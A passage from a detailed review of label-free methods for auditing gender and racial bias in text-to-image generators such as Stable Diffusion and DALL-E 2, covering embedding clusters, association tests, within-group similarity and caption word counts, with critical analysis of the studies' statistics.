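| Lowest | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Highest | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

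Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures in professions with very few or very many women, but fell 11 to 15 percentage points short in between, so it exaggerated the majority of men in fairly balanced professions. DALL-E 2 fell short everywhere, and its share of images in the "Black" regions stayed between 3.4 and 5.3 per cent even as the share of Black workers rose from 4.7 to 22.1 per cent. It also came last when Luccioni and colleagues counted gendered words in captions. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a technique for making the people in DALL-E 2's images more diverse, but outsiders couldn't tell whether or how it affected these images.

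Only the large gaps in this table are informative. The reported confidence intervals, about half a percentage point either way, cover sampling error but not the larger uncertainty about whether an image in a "woman" region would look like a woman to viewers. One region counts towards "woman" although "non-binary" is its most common gender phrase.

The rule matters even more for the "Black" regions. In region 22, the most common ethnicity phrase is "Southeast Asian", and "Black" is second. This region received 3.1 per cent of all profession images, compared with 2.7 and 1.9 per cent for the two regions where "Black" comes first. The three add up to 7.7 per cent, which is nearly all of the 7.8 per cent that the table's "Black" columns average over the three generators. Region 22 therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the images counted towards "Black". If the rule had required "Black" to come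 first, the average would have fallen to between 4 and 5 per cent, and the generators would have looked considerably worse.

Luccioni and colleagues used the same regions to evaluate 11 more generators, chosen from the most downloaded on Hugging Face. All were adaptations of Stable Diffusion, but they differed in how often their images fell into the "woman" and "Black" regions, and a generator's rate for one did not always predict its rate for the other. Further training on new images can evidently change who a generator depicts.

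The Hugging Face page also compares three professions in which US workers are mostly women. The two regions most associated with white men contained 10.5 per cent of the images of social assistants, 22.1 per cent of those of social workers and 49.8 per cent of those of psychologists. Typical pay rises in the same order, from 18 to 24 to 39 dollars an hour. Three professions are too few to establish a link with pay, but comparing the images with gender statistics alone would not have suggested one.

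### How many regions to use

The number of regions determines which differences the method can detect. With 12 regions, the main women's region mixes white and Latina women. Prompts with "Latino", "Latinx" or "Hispanic" produced 46 per cent of its images, and prompts with "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity produced 41 per cent. A generator that drew only white women could get the same score as one that drew only Latina women. Another region combines South Asian and Latino men. With 48 regions these groups mostly separate, but each region contains only about 42 reference images on average, and in many regions most of the images come from one generator.

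*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found something similar without identity prompts by clustering CLIP embeddings of faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two clusters corresponded to gender, and finer distinctions appeared only after each cluster was divided again. Even then, there were often fewer clusters than combinations of demographic groups. For pictures of pets, the first division tended to follow species. Clustering finds the largest visual differences first, and these may not be the ones an auditor cares about.

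The ranking of the three generators is fairly robust. In the March version, DALL-E 2 had the lowest entropy for professions and Stable Diffusion 1.4 the highest, with both encoders and with both 12 and 48 regions. The size of the gap is less certain. Dividing a generator's effective number for professions by its effective number for identity prompts gives the proportion of its range that it uses when the prompt doesn't specify an identity, which can be compared across settings. With BLIP and 12 regions, this is 47 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 34 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 25 per cent for DALL-E 2. With CLIP and 48 regions, it is 63, 46 and 47 per cent, so DALL-E 2 is no worse than Stable Diffusion 2. The evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the most diverse is therefore stronger than the evidence that DALL-E 2 was the least.

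### The identity phrases and the generators' stereotypes

The regions also depend on the list of ethnicities. Luccioni and colleagues started from the US census and added synonyms, and they acknowledge that the result is specific to North America. Four of the 17 options refer to Indigenous peoples of the Americas ("Native American", "American Indian", "Indigenous American" and "First Nations") and account for 480 of the 2,040 reference images. Only one option, accounting for 120 images, refers to South Asians. No option refers to people from the Middle East and North Africa, so a picture of someone who looks Egyptian will be assigned to whichever region is nearest.

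These proportions affect the scores because a group with more reference images can fill more regions. In the 12-region clustering, two regions consist almost entirely of images from the four Indigenous phrases. Almost no profession images fell into these two, since eight other regions received at least 96 per cent of each generator's profession images. This lowers every generator's entropy relative to the maximum. The same profession images would have received different scores with a different list of identity phrases.

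A more basic difficulty is that the audited generators also produced the reference images, so the regions contain the generators' stereotypes. On the Hugging Face page, one of the 24 regions consists entirely of people in large traditional headdresses. A picture of an Indigenous accountant in an ordinary suit would not count toward that region. It might be assigned to one of two other regions that contain Indigenous people in more contemporary settings, or be grouped with white or Latino office workers.

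The opposite error is also possible. In another region, over 80 per cent of the prompts contained "non-binary", and the people all have similar glasses and haircuts. A picture of an accountant with those glasses and that haircut could fall into this region regardless of the gender viewers perceived. With 12 regions, DALL-E 2 had the largest share of profession images in the main "non-binary" region, at 5.8 per cent, against 4.0 and 4.8 per cent for the other two generators. DALL-E 2 may have depicted slightly more gender variety, or it may only have produced more people with the features that the generators associate with the word.

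The method also assigns every image to some region, however poor the match. The Hugging Face page shows some of the least confident assignments, which include pictures with several faces, pictures of text and one picture of a dog. An auditor could reduce this problem by leaving out images that are far from every centre.

Luccioni and colleagues checked the assignments by looking at examples. Pictures of laboratory technicians in four of the regions looked like the people in the corresponding identity prompts. A stronger test would be to generate images from prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman CEO" and count how many fall into the regions for Black women. This would show how often a suit or an office causes an image to be assigned to the wrong region, and it would not require labelling anyone. It would still rely on the generator following the prompt, which someone would have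 to check by eye.

### Nearest neighbours instead of regions

*Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) adapted the method to evaluate FairT2I, the paper's technique for making generated people more varied. FairT2I uses a language model to list attributes that a prompt leaves open, such as gender, race and age. It then picks values at random and adds them to the prompt, so "nurse" might become "elderly Black male nurse".

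Their evaluation skips the clustering step and keeps every reference image as a separate anchor, together with the identity phrase that produced it. For each profession image, the program finds the $k$ anchors with the most similar embeddings and assigns the phrase that most of them share. It would classify an image as "Black woman" if four of its seven nearest anchors came from "Black woman" prompts.

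This method avoids choosing a number of regions, but it is label-based because it assigns a demographic category to every image. It differs from an ordinary classifier mainly in using generated images and their prompts as examples, instead of photographs that people have labelled.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of anchors. It first gives nine images for each combination of 18 ethnicities and three genders, which would make 486, but then gives 30, which matches the stated total of 1,620. The paper attributes the 18 ethnicities to *Stable Bias*, but the list there has 17 names.

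Sakurai and Sato generated 210 images per profession with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator from 2024, and tried $k$ = 5, 7 and 9. Without FairT2I, 84 to 86 per cent of the CEOs were classified as either "White man" or "Caucasian man", whichever $k$ they used. They take this as evidence that the results are robust, and for the combined figure it is. The two phrases considered separately are much less stable:

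| Class of CEO | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 7 | $k$ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White man" | 35.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| "Caucasian man" | 49.0% | 18.1% | 15.2% |
| Combined | 84.2% | 85.7% | 85.2% |

"White" and "Caucasian" are near-synonyms, so there is probably no consistent visual difference for the embeddings to encode. An effective number calculated from these classes would be different for each $k$, even with the same images. The auditor has to merge the synonyms first, which means deciding which ethnicity phrases refer to the same people.

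Other classes are hard to interpret. About a fifth of the computer programmers were classified as "Latino non-binary", although the prompts named no identity. Perhaps the anchors for that phrase share some feature with typical pictures of programmers, as the glasses in the *Stable Bias* region would suggest, but the percentages can't confirm this. The text also puts the share of women among the nurses at 77.0 per cent, but the five largest classes in the paper's table are all women and add up to about 95 per cent.

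With FairT2I, no class accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the CEOs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because FairT2I adds identity words to the prompts and the anchors also come from prompts with identity words. A picture of "a Black woman CEO" should resemble pictures of "a Black woman at work", even if both are stereotypes, so the evaluation mainly confirms that the added words had a visible effect. A separate survey gives more direct evidence of diversity. Its 20 participants rated the diversity of profession images at 2.79 out of 5 without FairT2I, and at 3.92 or 3.75 with it, depending on the language model.

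FairT2I could also make a bias worse. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, 49.0 per cent of the nurses were classified as multiracial women and hardly any as men. Sakurai and Sato attribute this to the language model, which sometimes listed only "female" as a possible gender for a profession, so the program had no other gender to pick. In another version of the paper, they return to ordinary labels, measuring gender and race with classifiers trained on the FairFace dataset.

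### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Luccioni and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion, and the newest model in FairT2I's nearest-neighbour evaluation is from 2024. Neither set of results is evidence about the people in current generators' images. More recent studies use parts of the approach for other purposes or go back to using labels.

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares images of objects, such as cars and laptops, generated from prompts that name different demographic groups. In plots of CLIP embeddings, the cars for different groups formed clearly separate clusters. The study then added an instruction to avoid stereotypical styles. Flux's clusters merged while the images stayed varied, GPT's collapsed into one tight cluster, and Qwen's remained largely separate. GPT had removed the difference between groups by making all the cars alike. It would still have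 scored well on a measure of the distance between groups, so that measure should be used with one of variety within groups.

*BiasIG* (2026) uses a model trained on FairFace to assign sex, race and age to each image of a person, and discards the image if the model repeatedly fails to answer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) uses three gender and seven ethnicity categories, and lists this as a limitation. Smith and colleagues count embedding analyses among the main kinds of automated audit, alongside attribute classifiers and models that answer questions or write captions.

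Anyone who repeats *Stable Bias* on a current generator should probably make new reference images. The 48-region results suggest that embeddings can separate images by generator even when the prompts name the same group, and images from a 2026 generator may look quite different from those made by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The old regions might therefore sort the new images partly by style. New reference images would avoid this, but they would also produce new regions, so the scores would be comparable with those from 2023 only if the auditor also assigned the old generators' images to the new regions.

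## Distances between and within groups of prompts

An auditor who measures distances between images does not have to choose a number of regions. The auditor can compare images from a neutral prompt with images from identity prompts, or compare the images within each group with one another. If the prompts define the groups, neither comparison requires labelling any image.

### Whether a neutral prompt is closer to "man" or "woman"

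Suppose an auditor generates one set of images from a neutral prompt and two more from identity prompts, set $A$ for men and set $B$ for women. The association score of each neutral image $x$ is a difference of mean cosine similarities:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(x, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(x, b)$$

A positive score means that the image is closer on average to the images of men. A prompt's score is the mean over all its neutral images. Subtracting the mean score of a second neutral prompt gives the differential association between the two. This subtraction removes any bias that both prompts share, as would occur if everything a generator draws were slightly closer to its images of men.

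The numbers in this example are invented:

| Image | Mean similarity to "man" images | Mean similarity to "woman" images | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| CEO 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| CEO 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Nurse 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Nurse 2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Nurse 3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.06 |

The mean scores are 0.05 for CEOs and −0.03 for nurses, so the differential association is 0.08. Dividing this by the standard deviation within each set, 0.03, gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of about 2.7, where 0.8 counts as large. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference by shuffling the six images between the two occupations. There are 20 ways to split them into two sets of three, and only the actual split and its reverse give a difference of at least 0.08 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.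 This is the lowest p-value the test can give with three images per prompt, so even complete separation isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The method stays label-free as long as the auditor only averages the scores. But an average near zero is ambiguous, because the generator may have drawn equal numbers of men and women, or only androgynous people. Plotting the individual scores can help, since a mixture of men and women may produce two separate peaks.

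### Eight association tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*T2IAT*, 2023) based a test of this kind on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. They object that counting labels assumes every image shows a member of exactly one group, an assumption that fails when an image shows several people or shows nobody clearly.

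The eight tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022, with CLIP embeddings and ten images per prompt. In the two gender tests, the neutral prompts had the form "a person studying science", and the identity prompts replaced "person" with words such as "woman", "girl", "man" and "boy". The other six tests added pleasant or unpleasant words instead. A positive number in the table means the first concept was closer than the second to the male or pleasant images.

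| Concepts | Attributes | Differential association | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | Male, female | 0.026 | < 0.001 | 0.64 |
| Science and arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | < 0.001 | 1.49 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.53 |
| Straight and gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 0.003 | 1.11 |
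| Light skin and dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.025 | 0.019 | −1.24 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.270 | 0.32 |
| Judaism and Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.003 | 0.442 | −0.10 |

Eight independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive. With a stricter threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006, only three results remain significant: careers and family, flowers and insects, and straight and gay. The result for skin tone is no longer significant, and its direction is surprising, since light skin was closer to the unpleasant images. Unpleasant words in a prompt could change the lighting, the facial expression or the whole scene, and the score doesn't show which of these the images have in common.

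Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator has no gender bias about science and arts, but their own check with human viewers suggests otherwise. Three students looked at 20 neutral images per concept and chose the gender they associated more closely with each image. They chose "male" for 75 per cent of the science images and 30 per cent of the arts images, compared with 75 per cent for careers and 40 per cent for family. The gap was therefore larger for science and arts, the pair for which the embedding test found no significant bias. Twenty images per concept is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 45 percentage points.

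The embedding test may have missed this gap because its scores were noisier. Dividing each differential association by its effect size gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for science and arts, compared with 0.04 for careers and family. The students' choices are labels, but they are used only to check the scores.

Another test used 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine images for each occupation. The neutral images of computer programmers and pharmacists were closer to the masculine images, while those of librarians and elementary school teachers were closer to the feminine images. Less predictably, neutral images of chemists were also closer to the feminine images, and those of police were not clearly closer to either.

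### The identities closest to "a person"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked what the same generator draws when the prompt is just "a front-facing photo of a person". They compared those images with images from prompts that specified one of three genders, one of six continents or 27 countries, or both a gender and a place. There were 136 prompts in total, with 50 images each. For every pair of prompts, they took all 2,500 pairs of images with one from each prompt, and averaged the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

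The images of "a person" had a mean similarity of 0.64 with those of "a man", 0.59 with "a woman" and 0.41 with "a person of nonbinary gender". Among continents, Europe was closest at 0.71, followed by North America at 0.68, while Africa scored 0.41 (0.43 in the paper's abstract). The closest country was the United States, at 0.77, and the furthest was Papua New Guinea, at 0.31. The method can also find the default within a continent. Images of "a person from Oceania" had a similarity of 0.77 with Australia and 0.74 with New Zealand, but only 0.31 with Papua New Guinea.

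The male default had exceptions. Images of "a person from Egypt" were much closer to images of Egyptian women (0.61) than to images of Egyptian men (0.44), and the images for Mexico and Bangladesh were also slightly closer to those of women.

The gap of 0.05 between "man" and "woman" is based on 2,500 comparisons, but these come from only 100 images, each used in 50 pairs. This makes the gap less certain than it would be with 2,500 independent comparisons, and an auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling images rather than pairs. Ghosh and Caliskan also rated the similarity of image pairs by eye, and their ratings agreed well with the cosines. They declined to classify anyone's gender or race by sight, but sorted faces into lighter- and darker-skinned, so the "light-skinned" in their title, unlike the finding about men, depends partly on labels.

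The score for "a person of nonbinary gender" is hard to interpret because the images for that phrase may show a stereotype, like the matching glasses and haircuts that *Stable Bias* found.

### Why similar images can look closer

Mean similarity also depends on how varied each set is. If we rescale every embedding to length 1 and let $m_X$ and $m_A$ be the averages of sets $X$ and $A$, then

$$\text{mean similarity} = m_X \cdot m_A = \lVert m_X \rVert \, \lVert m_A \rVert \cos\theta$$

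where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages. The length of $m_A$ is greater when the images in $A$ are more alike. Its square is their mean cosine similarity, including each image's similarity of 1 to itself.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average embedding has length 0.8 for CEOs, 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women, and that the CEO average has the same $\cos\theta$, 0.9, with each of the other two. The mean similarity is then 0.65 with men and 0.58 with women. The CEOs seem closer to men only because the generator's images of men are more alike than its images of women. Dividing each mean similarity by the length of the identity set's average embedding removes the difference.

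This effect probably doesn't explain the low score for Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan report very little variance in similarity within that set of images, and take this as a sign that the images are homogeneous. Low variance alone shows only that all pairs are about equally similar. But if the images were unusually alike, this would have raised their similarity to "a person".

### What else a gender word changes

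The distance between two images depends on everything the encoder represents, and changing a gender word in the prompt can change more of the image than the person. The best evidence comes from *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), which tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 on captions containing "person" or "people" and on copies with that word replaced by "woman" or "man", or the plural. The three versions of each caption shared a seed, which removes much of the random variation between their images.

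Images generated from neutral prompts were closer to those from masculine prompts than to those from feminine prompts. This held on all six image measures, from pixel structure to CLIP embeddings, for every generator and every set of captions. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and one set of 418 captions, the neutral images had a mean CLIP similarity of 0.820 to the masculine images and 0.805 to the feminine ones. The text embeddings of the neutral prompts were also closer to the masculine prompts (0.982) than to the feminine ones (0.980), so Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder.

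These figures are also a reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' claim that the generator amplifies stereotypes in the text. For computer programmers, the association they found was −0.0039 for the text embeddings and 0.0186 for the images. But text embeddings of prompts that differ by one word are nearly identical, so the number for the images could be larger partly because image embeddings differ more from one another.

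Wu and colleagues then used an object detector to compare what appeared in the pictures. For each object, they calculated the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts rather than feminine ones. In one set of captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, the share was 1 for bow ties, 0.91 for baseball teams, 0.31 for children, 0.22 for salad and 0 for veils. Objects named in the prompt usually appeared at similar rates for both genders. The differences were mainly in what the generator added without being asked, such as clothes and backgrounds.

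The objects in neutral images also matched those in masculine images more closely than those in feminine images did. Across 1,000 seeds for one caption about a person watching balloons, the similarity of the neutral images' object counts was 0.773 with the masculine images and 0.733 with the feminine ones. A neutral prompt can therefore be closer to "man" partly because of the clothes or the setting. An auditor studying stereotypes would want to detect this, but it is a source of error when measuring how often women appear.

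An identity word can also change how a picture is framed. Ghosh and Caliskan found that images of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women often showed and emphasised the body. Stable Diffusion's safety filter also replaced about 7 to 10 of every 50 images in the second group with black squares. Leaving these squares in a set lowers its similarity to any set of portraits. A similar error could arise if a generator produced blurrier or more distorted pictures for some groups.

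### Distances inside the generator

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, measure distances before a picture exists. Many generators remove noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the image to a small middle layer and then expands it again. SCALEX uses the values in that middle layer, known as H-space, as the embedding of a prompt. These values are normally unstable from one step of generation to the next, so the method uses an add-on that predicts the finished image in a single step. It then computes

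$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

where $h_0$, $h_f$ and $h_m$ are the embeddings of the neutral, female and male versions of a prompt, and $d$ is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. A positive $\Delta$ means that "a doctor" is closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor".

They tested ten professions, with ten prompts for each, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, 2023). To check the results, they generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to label the people as men or women. $\Delta$ does not use these labels. The table shows six of the professions.

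| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.000 | 60% | 0.011 |
| Scientist | 42% | 0.009 | 33% | 0.017 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.014 | 3% | 0.019 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.017 | 23% | 0.037 |
| Engineer | 2% | 0.039 | 7% | 0.043 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.047 | 0% | 0.092 |

Professions with a higher $\Delta$ generally had fewer women. Across all ten professions, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the share of women is about −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. That is strong enough to find heavily skewed professions but not to estimate the share of women. In SDXL, scientists and chefs had almost the same $\Delta$, although a third of the scientists and hardly any of the chefs were women. The $\Delta$ for teachers leaned slightly towards "male" even though 60 per cent of them were women, so a $\Delta$ of zero doesn't mean equal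 numbers of women and men.

The wording of the prompts matters too. Replacing "a female doctor" with "a doctor who is a woman", and likewise for men, gave results that correlated with the original results at 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 0.66 for SDXL. With "Ms." and "Mr.", the correlations fell to 0.72 and 0.50. Some prompts meant to be neutral also mention gender, such as a lawyer "at his desk" and a scientist presenting "her research findings". This probably shifted some of the results, since the method depends on the contrast between neutral and gendered wording.

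SCALEX can also suggest what explains an association. Zeng and colleagues compared the prompts "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman" with descriptions of hair that didn't mention gender. Of these descriptions, a bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to the prompt for a man, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to the prompt for a woman.

The method is fast, at about one second per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it requires access to the generator's internal values. It also works only on generators with a U-Net. Zeng and colleagues leave extending it to generators built on transformers, another type of network, for future work.

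### How alike the images of one group are

The simplest measure of within-group homogeneity is the mean cosine similarity between images from the same group. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used SDXL to generate 1,000 images for each of six races. They cropped the faces and computed embeddings with an existing network trained on photographs of celebrities. They then averaged each image's similarity to all the others of the same race.

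Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, and White faces were the least alike. In a small sample the researchers inspected, the Middle Eastern men all had beards and brown skin, and the women appeared to wear traditional clothes. To increase variety, the researchers trained SDXL further on portrait photographs from Flickr. The mean similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces.

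The groups in this comparison seem to come from the prompts, so the similarity scores need no labels. The study does use labels elsewhere. The network that produced the embeddings is also the middle stage of the researchers' own race and gender classifier, which they used to label the Flickr photographs by race before the additional training.

Homogeneous images can affect what viewers believe. In a survey experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Participants who first saw six SDXL images of bearded men showed more bias than people who saw no images, and those who saw a more varied set showed less.

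A high similarity within a group is difficult to interpret alone, because some of it may come from a portrait style that every group shares. Mucher and colleagues therefore subtract the mean similarity between that group and the others, and call the result the homogeneity gap:

$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{mean similarity within } g - \text{mean similarity between } g \text{ and other groups}$$

The subtraction introduces a different problem, because the gap also grows when a group looks unlike the others. Suppose two groups both have a within-group similarity of 0.40, but the first has a similarity of 0.35 with the remaining groups and the second has 0.25. Their gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, even though the faces are equally alike within each group. If most of the remaining images show white people, the gap largely reflects how different a group looks from them. An auditor should report both similarities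 as well as the gap.

### Homogeneity in three newer generators

Mucher and colleagues applied this measure to their 45,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell. The prompts named occupations, places or surnames but no race. They needed Gemini's label for every image before they could compare racial groups, so only the similarity step works without labels.

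Images of people Gemini classified as Black had the highest within-group similarity in all three generators. The effect was strongest in Flux Schnell, where the gap for these faces was 0.110 even though the generator produced the most varied faces overall. The pattern was less uniform for other groups. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the gap was larger for White faces (0.107) than for Asian faces (0.065).

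Darker-skinned faces were also more alike. For Imagen 4 Fast, mean similarity was 0.405 among faces with skin lightness below 40 out of 100, and 0.183 among those between 40 and 55. However, Imagen 4 Fast produced only 40 images in the darkest range, and they may look alike partly because of their prompts if many came from the same few. The difference was smaller for Flux Schnell, with a mean similarity of 0.342 for lightness below 40 and 0.251 for lightness of 70 and above.

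Label quality also affects these comparisons. Gemini and the human reviewers often disagreed about who looked Hispanic, and a category whose label is applied inconsistently will tend to contain more varied faces. A classifier that applies a label only to typical-looking faces would make the category less varied. Differences in homogeneity between racial groups can therefore partly reflect how the classifier assigns labels.

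Gaps for individual prompts avoid this problem because the prompt defines the group. In Imagen 4 Fast, the largest facial gaps among the reported surnames were 0.239 for Nguyen, 0.237 for Kim and 0.219 for Tran. In Flux Schnell, "a person from Memphis" had a gap of 0.140. But a large gap isn't necessarily a fault. For the surname Kim, the racial distribution of the images was close to the census distribution in all three generators. If nearly everyone with a surname belongs to one ethnic group, their faces will probably be more alike than those of people whose surname is common in several groups. A better test would compare Kim with another surname equally concentrated in one group.

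### Face embeddings and whole-image embeddings

For images classified as Asian, Mucher and colleagues found larger gaps with whole-image CLIP embeddings than with face embeddings in two generators:

| Generator | CLIP gap | Face gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.106 | 0.083 |

They take this to suggest that the images are more similar in style than in facial features. This may be right, but the two encoders don't share a scale, so a difference of 0.02 between them has no clear meaning. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that encoder's similarity scores would make the comparison fairer. Comparing groups using the same encoder is safer, as with the White and Asian faces in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

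Face embeddings leave out most of the clothing and background, so they would miss most of the objects Wu and colleagues found. Whole-image embeddings include those objects but can't show whether a high similarity comes from the people or their surroundings. The ID-style prompts used by Mucher and colleagues reduce this ambiguity, but they also suppress stereotypes that would appear in a more open scene.

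A face encoder may also be worse at telling people apart in some groups, which would give those groups higher similarity scores even if their faces varied as much as everyone else's. Faces classified as Black were the most alike in all three generators, which could come from a bias the generators share or from a bias in the encoder used to measure them all. The large gap for White faces in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo shows that the encoder doesn't make every other group look more homogeneous than White faces, but it doesn't rule out a problem with Black faces in particular.

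The results for SDXL offer a partial control. When AlDahoul and colleagues trained the generator further, the similarity of its Middle Eastern faces fell by 0.20 with the same encoder, so the encoder must have been able to register more variety than the original images had. That doesn't show whether the generated Middle Eastern faces were really more alike than the White ones. An auditor could test this by computing the same similarities for photographs of real people from each group and checking whether the generated faces are more alike than the real ones.

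The choice of prompts can affect the ranking. AlDahoul and colleagues used "Asian" as a single category, although it covers people from many countries who may look quite different. They also grouped men and women of each race together. If the White images had a more even mix of men and women than the Middle Eastern ones, this alone could make the White faces look more varied. Naming a gender in every prompt would remove that difference, and using countries instead of races would make the groups more comparable in breadth.

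## Counting words in open-ended descriptions

Distances between embeddings can show that two sets of images differ, but not how. To find out how, an auditor can ask a model to describe each picture without giving it a list of categories, and then count the words in the descriptions. If "suit" appears far more often in descriptions of CEOs than of nurses, the auditor has found one difference between the two sets.

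Luccioni and colleagues counted words in descriptions of images in *Stable Bias*, alongside their clustering of images. A captioning model wrote a sentence about each picture of a profession. BLIP answered a question about the person's appearance in a word or short phrase, and they used the same question for the embeddings. Neither model had to mention gender.

### Gender words in *Stable Bias*

Gender words such as "man" and "woman" appeared in 97.66 per cent of the captions but only 45.56 per cent of BLIP's answers. A sentence about a person needs a noun for them, and fewer than 1 per cent of the captions used "person". A one-word answer doesn't need that noun and can just as easily describe someone's clothes or expression.

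| Generator | "Woman", share of gendered captions | "Woman", share of gendered BLIP answers | BLIP answers with a gender word | "Woman", share of all BLIP answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.0% | 37.8% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33.5% | 31.1% | 44.5% | 13.8% |
| DALL-E 2 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 44.3% | 9.7% |

The first two columns leave out every description without a gender word. The last column includes them. It is the product of the two columns before it, and is approximate because the published figures are averages.

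For DALL-E 2, "woman" made up 22 per cent of the gendered answers but less than 10 per cent of all answers. Neither figure measures the share of women in the pictures, which could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if everyone BLIP described without a gender word was a man, to about 65 per cent, if they were all women. The captions leave much less doubt, because only about 1 per cent of those for DALL-E 2 lacked a gender word.

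The captions also help check whether BLIP was more likely to include gender in its output for women than for men. If it was, its share for "woman" should be clearly higher than the captioning model's. BLIP's share was 2 percentage points higher for DALL-E 2, 2 points lower for Stable Diffusion 2 and almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the comparison shows no consistent difference. However, the developers of both models used MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs with captions, so both models could make some of the same errors.

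Women made up 47 per cent of US workers in these professions on average. Their share in the captions was 27 points lower for DALL-E 2 and 9 points lower for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The largest gap for a single profession was for clerks, where women's share was 57 points lower in the captions than in the workforce. For singers, by contrast, it was 29 points higher.

None of the captions used "non-binary". This may say more about the captioning model's vocabulary than about the pictures.

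### Whether a caption is a label

A caption such as "a woman sitting at a desk" labels the gender of one generated person, even though nobody asked for a label. Luccioni and colleagues reply that they do not treat the captions as "a ground truth, but a feature among others".

This is a good answer to the charge that Luccioni and colleagues mistake a model's guess for a fact, but their captions still label people. Researchers who label images directly often say that they record only perceived gender, and they are still assigning labels. Luccioni and colleagues also compare the share of "woman" captions with labour statistics, as a label-based audit would. Because nearly all the captions contained gender words, the captioning model in practice sorted people into two categories.

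Open-ended text could still have the advantage of revealing differences that nobody had thought to ask about. Luccioni and colleagues made little use of this because they mostly counted gender words and names of professions.

The captioning model can also add its own biases. Luccioni and colleagues cite earlier research in which captioning models associated women with shopping and men with snowboarding, and wrote poorer captions for images of people with darker skin. If a captioning model writes "man" because the image shows a hard hat, auditors will attribute the captioning model's stereotype to the generator.

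### What describers leave out

Word counts are even harder to interpret for race than for gender, because people tend to mention whatever departs from an assumed default. Linguists call this markedness. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, explains that the term originally described grammar, as when a final "s" marks an English plural and the singular is unmarked. Later writers applied it to social groups. Men are often the unmarked default, and American texts usually refer to white people without mentioning their race.

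van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found this pattern in descriptions of 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions per photograph in each of English, Dutch and German. Describers often used words such as "black" or "Asian" for people who were not white. In Dutch and German, they called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions had just five exceptions to this rule.

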